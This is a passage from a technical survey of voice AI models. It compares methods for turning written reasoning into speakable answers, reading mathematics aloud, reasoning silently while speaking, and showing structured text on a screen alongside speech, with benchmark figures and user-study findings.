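The verbalizers most clearly improved conciseness, with ReVerT scoring 0.73 points higher than ordinary reasoning on GSM8K and 0.97 higher on SciBench. On GSM8K, however, listeners found ReVerT's answers slightly harder to understand than ordinary reasoning and rated them slightly lower overall. With 60 ratings per figure, both of these drops could be due to chance. The sequential verbalizer had no such drop, so the cause may be that ReVerT summarizes a solution before seeing all of it, as with the missing 30 girls.

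On the Wikipedia questions, the plain speech prompt was rated highest on three of the four scales and tied for first on naturalness, so a second model is probably unnecessary for questions like these. The ratings don't reflect whether an answer was right. The fine-tuned model scored 4.33 overall on GSM8K even though its accuracy there was only 69 percent.

The most surprising figure is the 4.55 for the naturalness of ordinary reasoning on GSM8K. Those answers averaged 67 non-vocalizable characters, and it's hard to believe that listeners would have been so generous if they had heard them all. The way the measure counts symbols may explain part of this. Chat models often write their working in LaTeX, a typesetting language that describes formulas with typed commands, so a line of the school problem might look like this:

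```
\[ \text{Girls} = \frac{50}{100} \times 60 = 30 \]
```

This line contains 15 backslashes, brackets and equals signs, and five such lines would exceed the average. But an engine that understands LaTeX could read it as "girls equals fifty over one hundred times sixty, which equals thirty". That's a little stiff, but people talk like this when they explain a calculation.

The recordings came from gpt-4o-mini-tts, a speech engine based on a language model. It may well have read the formulas this way or skipped the symbols, but Woo and colleagues don't report what it said. The instruction to ignore the voice could also have led raters to forgive odd readings.

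Newer engines probably handle simple notation better than the character count suggests, but they aren't reliable. Even the best of the six engines compared earlier misread more than half of the deliberately difficult English cases with formulas, units and symbols. The count is still useful for finding text that an engine has to interpret, but developers have to listen to the audio to learn what users hear.

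### Reading mathematics aloud

Removing the symbols is no use when the listener needs the formula itself. A blind student listening to a physics paper, for example, needs to hear every term. Hyeon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *MathReader*, built a document reader for this purpose. It has five steps:

1. A program called Nougat reads the page image and produces text with the formulas in LaTeX.
2. Ordinary code finds the formulas by the marks around them.
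3. A small language model, T5-small, translates each formula into spoken English. The team trained it on an existing collection of formulas paired with spoken versions.
4. The code puts the translations back into the text.
5. A speech engine called VITS reads everything aloud.

For example, MathReader turns `e^{ix}` into "e to the power of i x". Hyeon and colleagues used a language model because formulas have too many forms for fixed rules like Vapi's to cover easily.

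They tested it by transcribing the audio with a speech recognizer and comparing the transcript with readings they had typed by hand. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct version.

| Reader | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| MathReader | 28.1% |
| Microsoft Edge | 51.0% |
| Adobe Acrobat | 61.7% |
| MathReader without the translation step | 66.3% |

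In the last row, VITS received raw LaTeX and skipped or misread many formulas. The translation step therefore helped a great deal, though an error rate of 28.1 percent is still high. Some of those errors came from the recognizer, which could transcribe the letter "y" as "why".

A reading can also get every word right and still be ambiguous. One of the test formulas was:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{5}\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)$$

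MathReader read the part in brackets as "1 over n minus 1 over n plus 1". A listener could take the final "plus 1" as a separate term rather than part of the last denominator. The printed formula adds up to five-sixths, but read that way it adds up to 5. Saying "1 over the quantity n plus 1" would fix this but would take longer to read. Word error rate won't reflect the problem if the typed version also leaves out the brackets.

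MathReader took an average of 23.6 seconds to process a page, and recognizing the text took more than half of that time. That delay is acceptable for a document that takes minutes to hear. A voice assistant could skip recognition because its answer is already text, but it would still need to translate any formulas, which took MathReader nearly five seconds per page.

ReVerT mostly leaves formulas out. In a SciBench probability problem, the written solution contained a fraction for converting a value to a standard scale, and ReVerT reduced this to "we standardize X minus Y". It also rounded the answer from 0.4207 to 0.42. This version would suit someone who wants the result, but not a student trying to learn the method. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that users can't choose how much detail ReVerT gives.

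### Is speakable wording really to blame?

The speech prompt and the fine-tuning both made the models less accurate, but this doesn't prove that speakable wording was the cause. The ordinary reasoning prompt included an instruction to work step by step. The speech prompt didn't, and it required concise answers without equations. A model given the speech prompt will probably do less working, so it might make more mistakes even if its answer weren't meant to be read aloud.

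The fine-tuned model had the same disadvantage. It learned to produce a summary of about 45 words immediately, whereas GPT-4.1 mini had written a full solution before summarizing it for the training data. A fairer test would have asked the models to work through every step in plain spoken English. If they still did worse than with equations, the wording would be a more likely cause.

The speech prompt's effect on GSM8K scores also varied, with a loss of 1.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.6 for GPT-4o mini. All three models are small or old by current standards, and a stronger one might solve grade-school problems with little written working. Each test was a single question, so the results don't show whether ReVerT could handle a follow-up such as "Where did the 30 come from?"

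Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *STITCH*. They trained one speech model on examples with and without hidden reasoning, which the model writes as text but doesn't speak. A system prompt then switched the reasoning on or off. The model got 62.2 percent of GSM8K problems right with reasoning on and 37.3 percent with it off. It had learned the same style of spoken answer in both cases, so the missing reasoning accounts for the 25-point difference. This suggests that a model can answer accurately in speakable text if it works through the problem in text it doesn't speak.

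Current voice models show a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives scores on Big Bench Audio, difficult reasoning questions the company adapted from a text benchmark. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 71.8 percent with minimal reasoning and 96.6 percent with high reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live went from 71.3 to 96.6 percent. The trade-off Woo and colleagues found is therefore much less of a problem for models that can reason silently, although doing so takes time.

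### When the second model loses the answer

Separating reasoning from wording can lower accuracy more on harder problems than it did on GSM8K. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested voice systems on 115 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 got 74.8 percent right in text, and OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime got 6.1 percent. Most of that gap probably doesn't come from speech, because the older text model GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, got only 10.4 percent.

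In Lin and colleagues' more relevant test, GPT-5 reasoned and Llama 3.3 70B narrated the solution. The pair got 59.1 percent, about 18 fewer problems than GPT-5 alone. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the narrator, which introduced contradictions because it had to turn parts of a complicated solution into speech as it went. Another test required exact wording from a long document, a task unsuited to a summarizer. GPT-5 got 80.8 percent on it and the pair got 0.2 percent.

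The narrator was much larger than ReVerT, so size alone doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. But it was a general-purpose model, whereas Woo and colleagues trained ReVerT on thousands of examples of this task. Competition problems also have longer solutions, with more places for a summary to go wrong. The figure of 18 problems is uncertain too, since GPT-5 scored 11 points lower on the same problems at a higher reasoning setting. Even so, developers who add a verbalizer should check the spoken answer against the written one, especially for difficult questions.

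### Reasoning before, during and between sentences

Zhang and colleagues classify speech models that reason by whether they do so before speaking, between pieces of speech, or while the user is still talking. Reasoning before speaking is the simplest approach, but it can cause a long silence. StepAudio 3 Realtime has the top reasoning score on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 99.7 percent, but takes 8.83 seconds to produce its first audio.

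STITCH reasons between chunks of speech, which is possible because the model generates tokens faster than the speech plays. Each chunk lasts about two seconds and takes 39 tokens to generate. On the hardware Chiang and colleagues used, the model generates about 160 tokens in two seconds. That leaves time for up to 121 tokens of hidden reasoning while the user listens, and the team used 100.

One version, STITCH-R, generates its first 100 tokens of reasoning before it speaks. STITCH-S speaks first, so it starts as quickly as a model that doesn't reason.

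| Method | GSM8K correct |
|---|---|
| Trained and run without reasoning | 35.7% |
| All reasoning before speech | 64.9% |
| STITCH-R | 58.7% |
| STITCH-S | 56.7% |

STITCH-S keeps most of the benefit of reasoning with no extra delay, partly because its first chunk often just restates the question, which requires no reasoning. This repetition isn't ideal for the listener. Woo and colleagues removed it from their training summaries, and OpenAI also told models to avoid it in its 2025 guidance for voice.

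The design also ties the amount of reasoning to the length of the answer. Chiang and colleagues removed training examples in which the reasoning would outlast the speech, so the model learned to finish reasoning before it stopped speaking. This makes the design a poor fit for problems that need long reasoning but have a one-word answer, unless the model pads the answer to gain time. The 2026 paper *Thinking-while-speaking* uses a reward during training to control the length of each block of reasoning, which should at least make the pauses more predictable.

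Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, fill the silence during reasoning with spoken progress reports. A small second model speaks a sentence when the reasoning starts and can add others when the reasoning reaches a preliminary conclusion. On spoken math problems, accuracy was 74.5 percent without reasoning, 88.5 percent with silent reasoning and 87.6 percent with thinking aloud. Thinking aloud cut the average silence from 12.82 seconds to 0.36.

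However, the system lets a progress report finish even if the final answer is ready, which delayed the answer by an average of 4.34 seconds. In one example, a user asks how many fish have disappeared from a pond, and the assistant restates the whole problem before answering four. People still preferred thinking aloud to silence in 85.3 percent of comparisons. Ao and colleagues didn't have them compare it with a simple "Let me think", so it isn't clear how much the more detailed reports helped.

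A progress report can also let the user catch and correct a mistake. In another example, the spoken output includes the model's mistaken assumption that a distance of "64 seconds" must mean 64 feet. The researchers present such corrections as a possible future use, because their system can't yet handle interruptions.

Commercial models use shorter phrases. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes five levels of reasoning for GPT-Realtime-2 and optional openings such as "let me check that". On the leaderboard, its first audio took 1.12 seconds with minimal reasoning and 1.14 seconds with high, while the delay for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from 0.96 to 2.99 seconds. An opening phrase could explain why GPT-Realtime-2's delay barely changed, if the test counts that phrase as the first audio.

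*The Silent Thought* (2026) proposes latent reasoning for full-duplex models, which means the model reasons with internal numbers instead of words. A verbalizer would then have no equations to clean up, but developers couldn't check the reasoning by reading it.

### Good reasoning and poor conversation

Hidden reasoning keeps equations out of the speech, but a model still has to learn how to word its answer. The Chinese company StepFun found this with its Step-Audio models, which write their reasoning as text before replying. According to the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), earlier audio models often did worse when they reasoned longer, partly because they reasoned about a transcript rather than the sound. StepFun trained its model to refer to what it heard, and a real-time version scored 96.1 percent on Big Bench Audio with a delay of 0.92 seconds.

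StepFun trained the model partly by rewarding correct answers. The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that, as a side effect, replies became "terse, mechanical, and emotionally flat" after long training of this kind. A reward for correct answers does not train the model to explain them pleasantly. Cho's listeners complained of almost the opposite fault, and by a measure such as word count, the change would have looked like an improvement.

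To correct this, StepFun added training on people's preferences between whole replies. The score on a test of long spoken conversations rose from 24.6 to 41.2, while the score on spoken math fell from 95.1 to 93.7. The conversation test covers memory, consistency and following instructions, and StepFun scored the model's text output. The report claims that the new replies sound more natural, but it includes no ratings from people who listened to them.

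## Listen-Write-Speak: showing structured text while speaking

A verbalizer leaves out most of what the reasoning model wrote. Zhang and colleagues argue that this wastes much of what language models do well. If a developer asks aloud for a binary search in Python, a text model can return code that runs, but a voice model can only read the code aloud, and the developer has to type it out. Their design, Listen-Write-Speak, shows the full written answer on a screen while speaking a shorter version.

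Splitting an answer this way is an old idea. *Challenges in Supporting Exploratory Search through Voice Assistants* (2020) suggests that an assistant asked about flights to Paris could reply briefly aloud and show the possible routes. ChatGPT's visual cards do something similar for topics such as weather. In Listen-Write-Speak, a single model writes whatever text the request needs while it speaks and listens.

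### What happens in one second

The model divides a conversation into one-second units. It has a channel for listening, which is always on, a channel for visible writing, and a channel for speaking, which it uses only when replying. Each unit works like this:

1. A special marker opens the unit, followed by the user's latest second of audio, stored as ten tokens.
2. The model generates a second marker, which decides what kind of unit this is. One marker opens a written note, and the other opens speech.
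3. If the user is still talking, the model writes a short note about what it has heard so far, or leaves the note empty.
4. If the model is replying, it first generates the next few words of speech. An end marker sends them to a speech engine, and while the engine voices them, the model writes the next piece of screen text.
5. A closing marker ends the unit, and the next second of audio arrives.

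All of this forms one long sequence, so each new word can depend on everything the model has heard, written and said. An interruption from the user arrives as audio in the next unit. Zhang and colleagues built the system on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, and left the audio encoder and speech engine unchanged during this training.

Other full-duplex models also generate text alongside their speech, but for different purposes. In *DuplexSLA* (2026), the extra text channel carries transcripts, plans, and requests to other software.

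### A summary of meeting decisions

Zhang and colleagues mention a meeting summary as an example but print a full record only for a question about a novel. Here is how the meeting request might work, assuming that the team has just discussed its decisions within the model's hearing:

| Second | The user says | The model writes | The model says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Can you sum up" | | |
| 2 | "the key decisions" | | |
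| 3 | "we've just made?" | The user wants the team's decisions. | |
| 4 | | Column headings | "You made three" |
| 5 | | The launch date and who is responsible | "decisions. The main" |
| 6 | | The budget and who is responsible | "one is to" |
| 7 | | The customer test and who is responsible | "launch on May" |
| 8 | | | "twelfth." |

The written reply is ordinary Markdown, which the app displays as a table:

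```
| Decision               | Owner |
|------------------------|-------|
| Launch on May 12       | Priya |
| Cap budget at $40,000  | Tom   |
| Test with 20 customers | Ana   |
```

The model can keep the table because the speech engine never receives the vertical bars and so can't read them aloud. The team hears the most important decision and can check the names and the budget on the screen.

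In the example, the speech and the text could also contradict each other, because the model says "three" before it has written any rows. If it then identifies a fourth decision, it can add a row but can't change what it has already said. The shared context makes such contradictions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

A whole meeting would be harder, because the training sequences were at most 4,096 tokens long, which is less than seven minutes of audio even without any text. For an hour-long meeting, a developer would probably need another way to give the model the earlier discussion.

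### Training data from text conversations

No public dataset had notes for each second of a conversation, so Zhang and colleagues made one from written questions and answers. A larger model, Qwen3 235B, produced two new texts for each pair:

- *Running notes* on the question. The software cut the question into one-second pieces, at about 3.5 English words a second, and told the larger model to use only the words that would have arrived by then.
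- *A spoken reply*, which had to be friendly, 30 to 40 percent as long as the written answer, and free of details that weren't in it.

The original answer became the screen text, with its structure intact. This is the main difference from datasets such as UltraVoice, which reworded requests for code so that the answers would suit speech.

The team then matched the texts to real recordings, added random silences between turns, and inserted interruptions into some conversations. This produced 500,000 examples in Chinese and English.

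The length rule is a crude way to divide an answer between speech and the screen. A 600-word report would get a spoken reply of 180 to 240 words, which takes more than a minute to say, even if one sentence would be enough. The prompt doesn't specify which facts the listener needs to hear and which can appear only on the screen.

The larger model also had the complete written answer when it composed the spoken one. Listen-Write-Speak has to start speaking before it has written its answer, so it must learn to predict what it will write.

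### Why notes and replies have separate markers

The model uses one pair of markers for notes made while listening and another for the written reply. Zhang and colleagues justify this with an inequality about entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is:

$$H\Big(\sum_s \pi_s P_s\Big) \ge \sum_s \pi_s H(P_s)$$

Here *P*<sub>s</sub> is the set of probabilities for the next token in state *s*, such as taking notes or writing a reply, and π<sub>s</sub> is the probability of being in that state. The left side is the uncertainty about the next token when no marker identifies the state, and the right side is the average uncertainty when one does.

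The two sides are equal if the model can already tell which state it is in. It should often be able to, because it generates speech just before each piece of the written reply. The inequality therefore shows that separate markers can reduce uncertainty, but not by how much.

Zhang and colleagues also trained one version of the model without the notes and another without the written reply. On the harder English part of URO-Bench, a test of spoken understanding and reasoning, the full model averaged 78.0, compared with 75.6 without the notes and 68.8 without the written reply. The notes and the written reply therefore both seem to help, but these scores don't show whether each needs its own markers.

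### Scores for the two channels

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the channels agreed by giving GPT-5 the question, the written reply and the words of the spoken reply for 636 requests. GPT-5 judged the speech factually consistent with the writing in 589 cases (92.6 percent) and inconsistent in the other 47, or about one in 14. A user who hears "May twelfth" and sees "May 21" can't tell which is right. The test can't detect an error that appears in both channels.

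The score of 4.72 out of 5 comes from the AlpacaEval part of VoiceBench, which uses spoken requests but scores text. The same model scored 4.21 when only the words meant for speech were counted. Across all of VoiceBench, it scored 73.8 with the written text and 65.7 without it.

The written text helped much more on some tasks than on others. On a test of following precise instructions, the score was 37.4 with the text and 19.1 with speech alone. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the scores were almost the same, presumably because a spoken sentence can easily convey the answer. These results fit the argument for a screen, though the judges of the open-ended answers read them and didn't have to listen and read at the same time.

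Writing also seems to improve the model's reasoning. In a separate comparison on spoken math problems, a version trained to write got 52.3 percent right, and one trained only to speak got 42.6 percent. STITCH showed a similar benefit from hidden reasoning, but here the user can read the reasoning. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds some independent evidence that speaking reduces accuracy. It found that two other models, Step-Audio 2 and Baichuan-Audio, gave substantially less accurate text answers when they also had to produce speech.

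The results on Full-Duplex-Bench, a test of conversational timing, show whether all this writing makes the model slow or clumsy in conversation:

| Measure | Listen-Write-Speak | GPT-Realtime | PersonaPlex | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke during the user's pause (lower is better) | 1% | 12% | 66% | 98% |
| Replied when the user finished | 97% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Delay before that reply | 0.48 s | 1.47 s | 0.07 s | 0.27 s |
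| Quality after an interruption, rated by GPT-4o | 4.02 | 3.85 | 4.21 | 0.77 |
| Took over when it should have kept listening (lower is better) | 53% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

Listen-Write-Speak waited through pauses and still replied quickly, and it is hard to do both. PersonaPlex was faster but often spoke too soon. However, the last row shows a real weakness in Listen-Write-Speak, which took over in more than half of the moments when a good listener would say "mm-hmm" at most.

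Zhang and colleagues report no user tests, so their results don't show whether people can comfortably listen to one version of an answer while reading another.

### People who listened and looked

The closest evidence is *VoCa* (Ge, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes a voice agent that talks while adding notes, tables and diagrams to a canvas. The agent works differently from Listen-Write-Speak. A text model, GPT-5.6, plans the speech and the drawing together, and software triggers each canvas change when the speech engine reaches a particular word. Eighteen students and recent graduates used the agent for five days, in 251 sessions.

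The 18 participants gave the system an average usability score of 76.9 out of 100, which counts as good. Sixteen understood how the speech and the canvas were related, but only 11 agreed that the two complemented each other. Seven sometimes struggled to follow both. One participant asked how to store different fruits and was pleased to get a comparison table without requesting it. Another put the phone aside during the spoken answer and looked at the diagram afterwards.

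That second habit suggests that speech and on-screen text don't have to interfere with each other, as long as the text stays in place. A participant learning Dutch asked the agent to write down its examples because hearing them wasn't enough to remember them. Others were annoyed when the agent said something useful but never wrote it on the canvas. At least once, the agent promised a yellow highlight and produced a blue one.

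Unlike Ge and colleagues' study, *GenComUI* (2025) included a speech-only version for comparison. Twenty people gave a robot spoken instructions for moving around an office. In one version, the robot drew its understanding of the task on a map while it talked. In the other, its screen showed only a face, and participants had the same map on paper. Nineteen preferred the drawings, and the median usability score was 73.75 with them and 63.75 without.

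People took a median of 6 minutes 47 seconds with the drawings and 5 minutes 26 seconds without them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The median number of turns was 11 in both cases. Routes through a building are unusually well suited to pictures, so the preference might be weaker for other requests.

In *Screen or No Screen?*, Chen, Roy and colleagues (2023) had 16 people aged 70 to 97 use an Amazon speaker with a touchscreen and one without, each for 15 days after a short practice period. Participants liked seeing information on the screen and completed a daily health survey more consistently with it. They still answered mostly by voice, even though touch was about 20 percent quicker.

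#### What the screen should show

A screen can show a transcript, a summary or material that the speech leaves out. *Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026) compared transcripts with summaries. Forty-eight people had a short voice conversation on their phones, with either a full transcript or a compact list of topics and decisions on the screen. A game interrupted them for about a minute, and they later summarized the conversation from memory.

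There was no reliable difference between the transcript and the topic list. People resumed talking after a median of 2.9 seconds with the transcript and 3.3 seconds with the topic list. A language model scored their summaries as containing 27 and 22 percent of the key points, respectively. The study was small, so it could detect only large effects, and it doesn't show whether having a screen helped, because everyone had one. But the low scores suggest that people remember little detail from even a short conversation, which is a reason to save something like a table of decisions.

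Printed words can also interfere with spoken ones. *Personalized Visual Support After Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a theory of multimedia learning in which pictures and narration use separate mental channels, and printed text should not duplicate the narration. The Listen-Write-Speak answer about the novel comes close to duplicating it. In 13 seconds, the model speaks 32 words and writes 73, and both versions mention the Buendía family, Macondo, time, fate and isolation in slightly different wording. The meeting table repeats much less of the speech, so it should be easier to use.

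Ge and colleagues suggest keeping an example and its key terms visible while the agent explains, in short stretches of speech, how they relate. More generally, it makes sense to speak the conclusion and show anything people need to compare, copy or find again. But the choice also depends on the person. One of their participants found that a diagram of tourist attractions made the information harder to read, and another thought the canvas was too large for an answer with only a few points.

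### When the user can't look

None of this helps someone who is driving, has no screen or can't see it. On a test drive with an early version of *Souffleur*, someone complained, "all of it is too much for me". Wolter and colleagues also cite a driving-simulator study in which people rated a display of key words more usable than two richer ones. Some users in *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026), a study of assistants in virtual reality, found speech without text hard to take in fully, while some wanted speech only when driving.

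Listen-Write-Speak takes only audio from the user, so it can't detect whether the user is looking at the screen. In the meeting example, a driver would learn the launch date but not the budget or who is responsible for what. A developer could supply different instructions for a user without a screen, as LiveKit does for typed and spoken turns. But the model would also need training examples in which the speech covers everything essential, because the spoken reply in the current data is always the short version.

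A screen reader can make the table easy for a blind user to explore, but if it announces new text as it appears, it will talk over the model. An app could wait until the model finishes speaking and then offer the table.

Zhang and colleagues warn that even users who can see the screen may act on the spoken summary before they have read the rest. They also warn that fluent speech beside a polished document can make a wrong answer seem more trustworthy.
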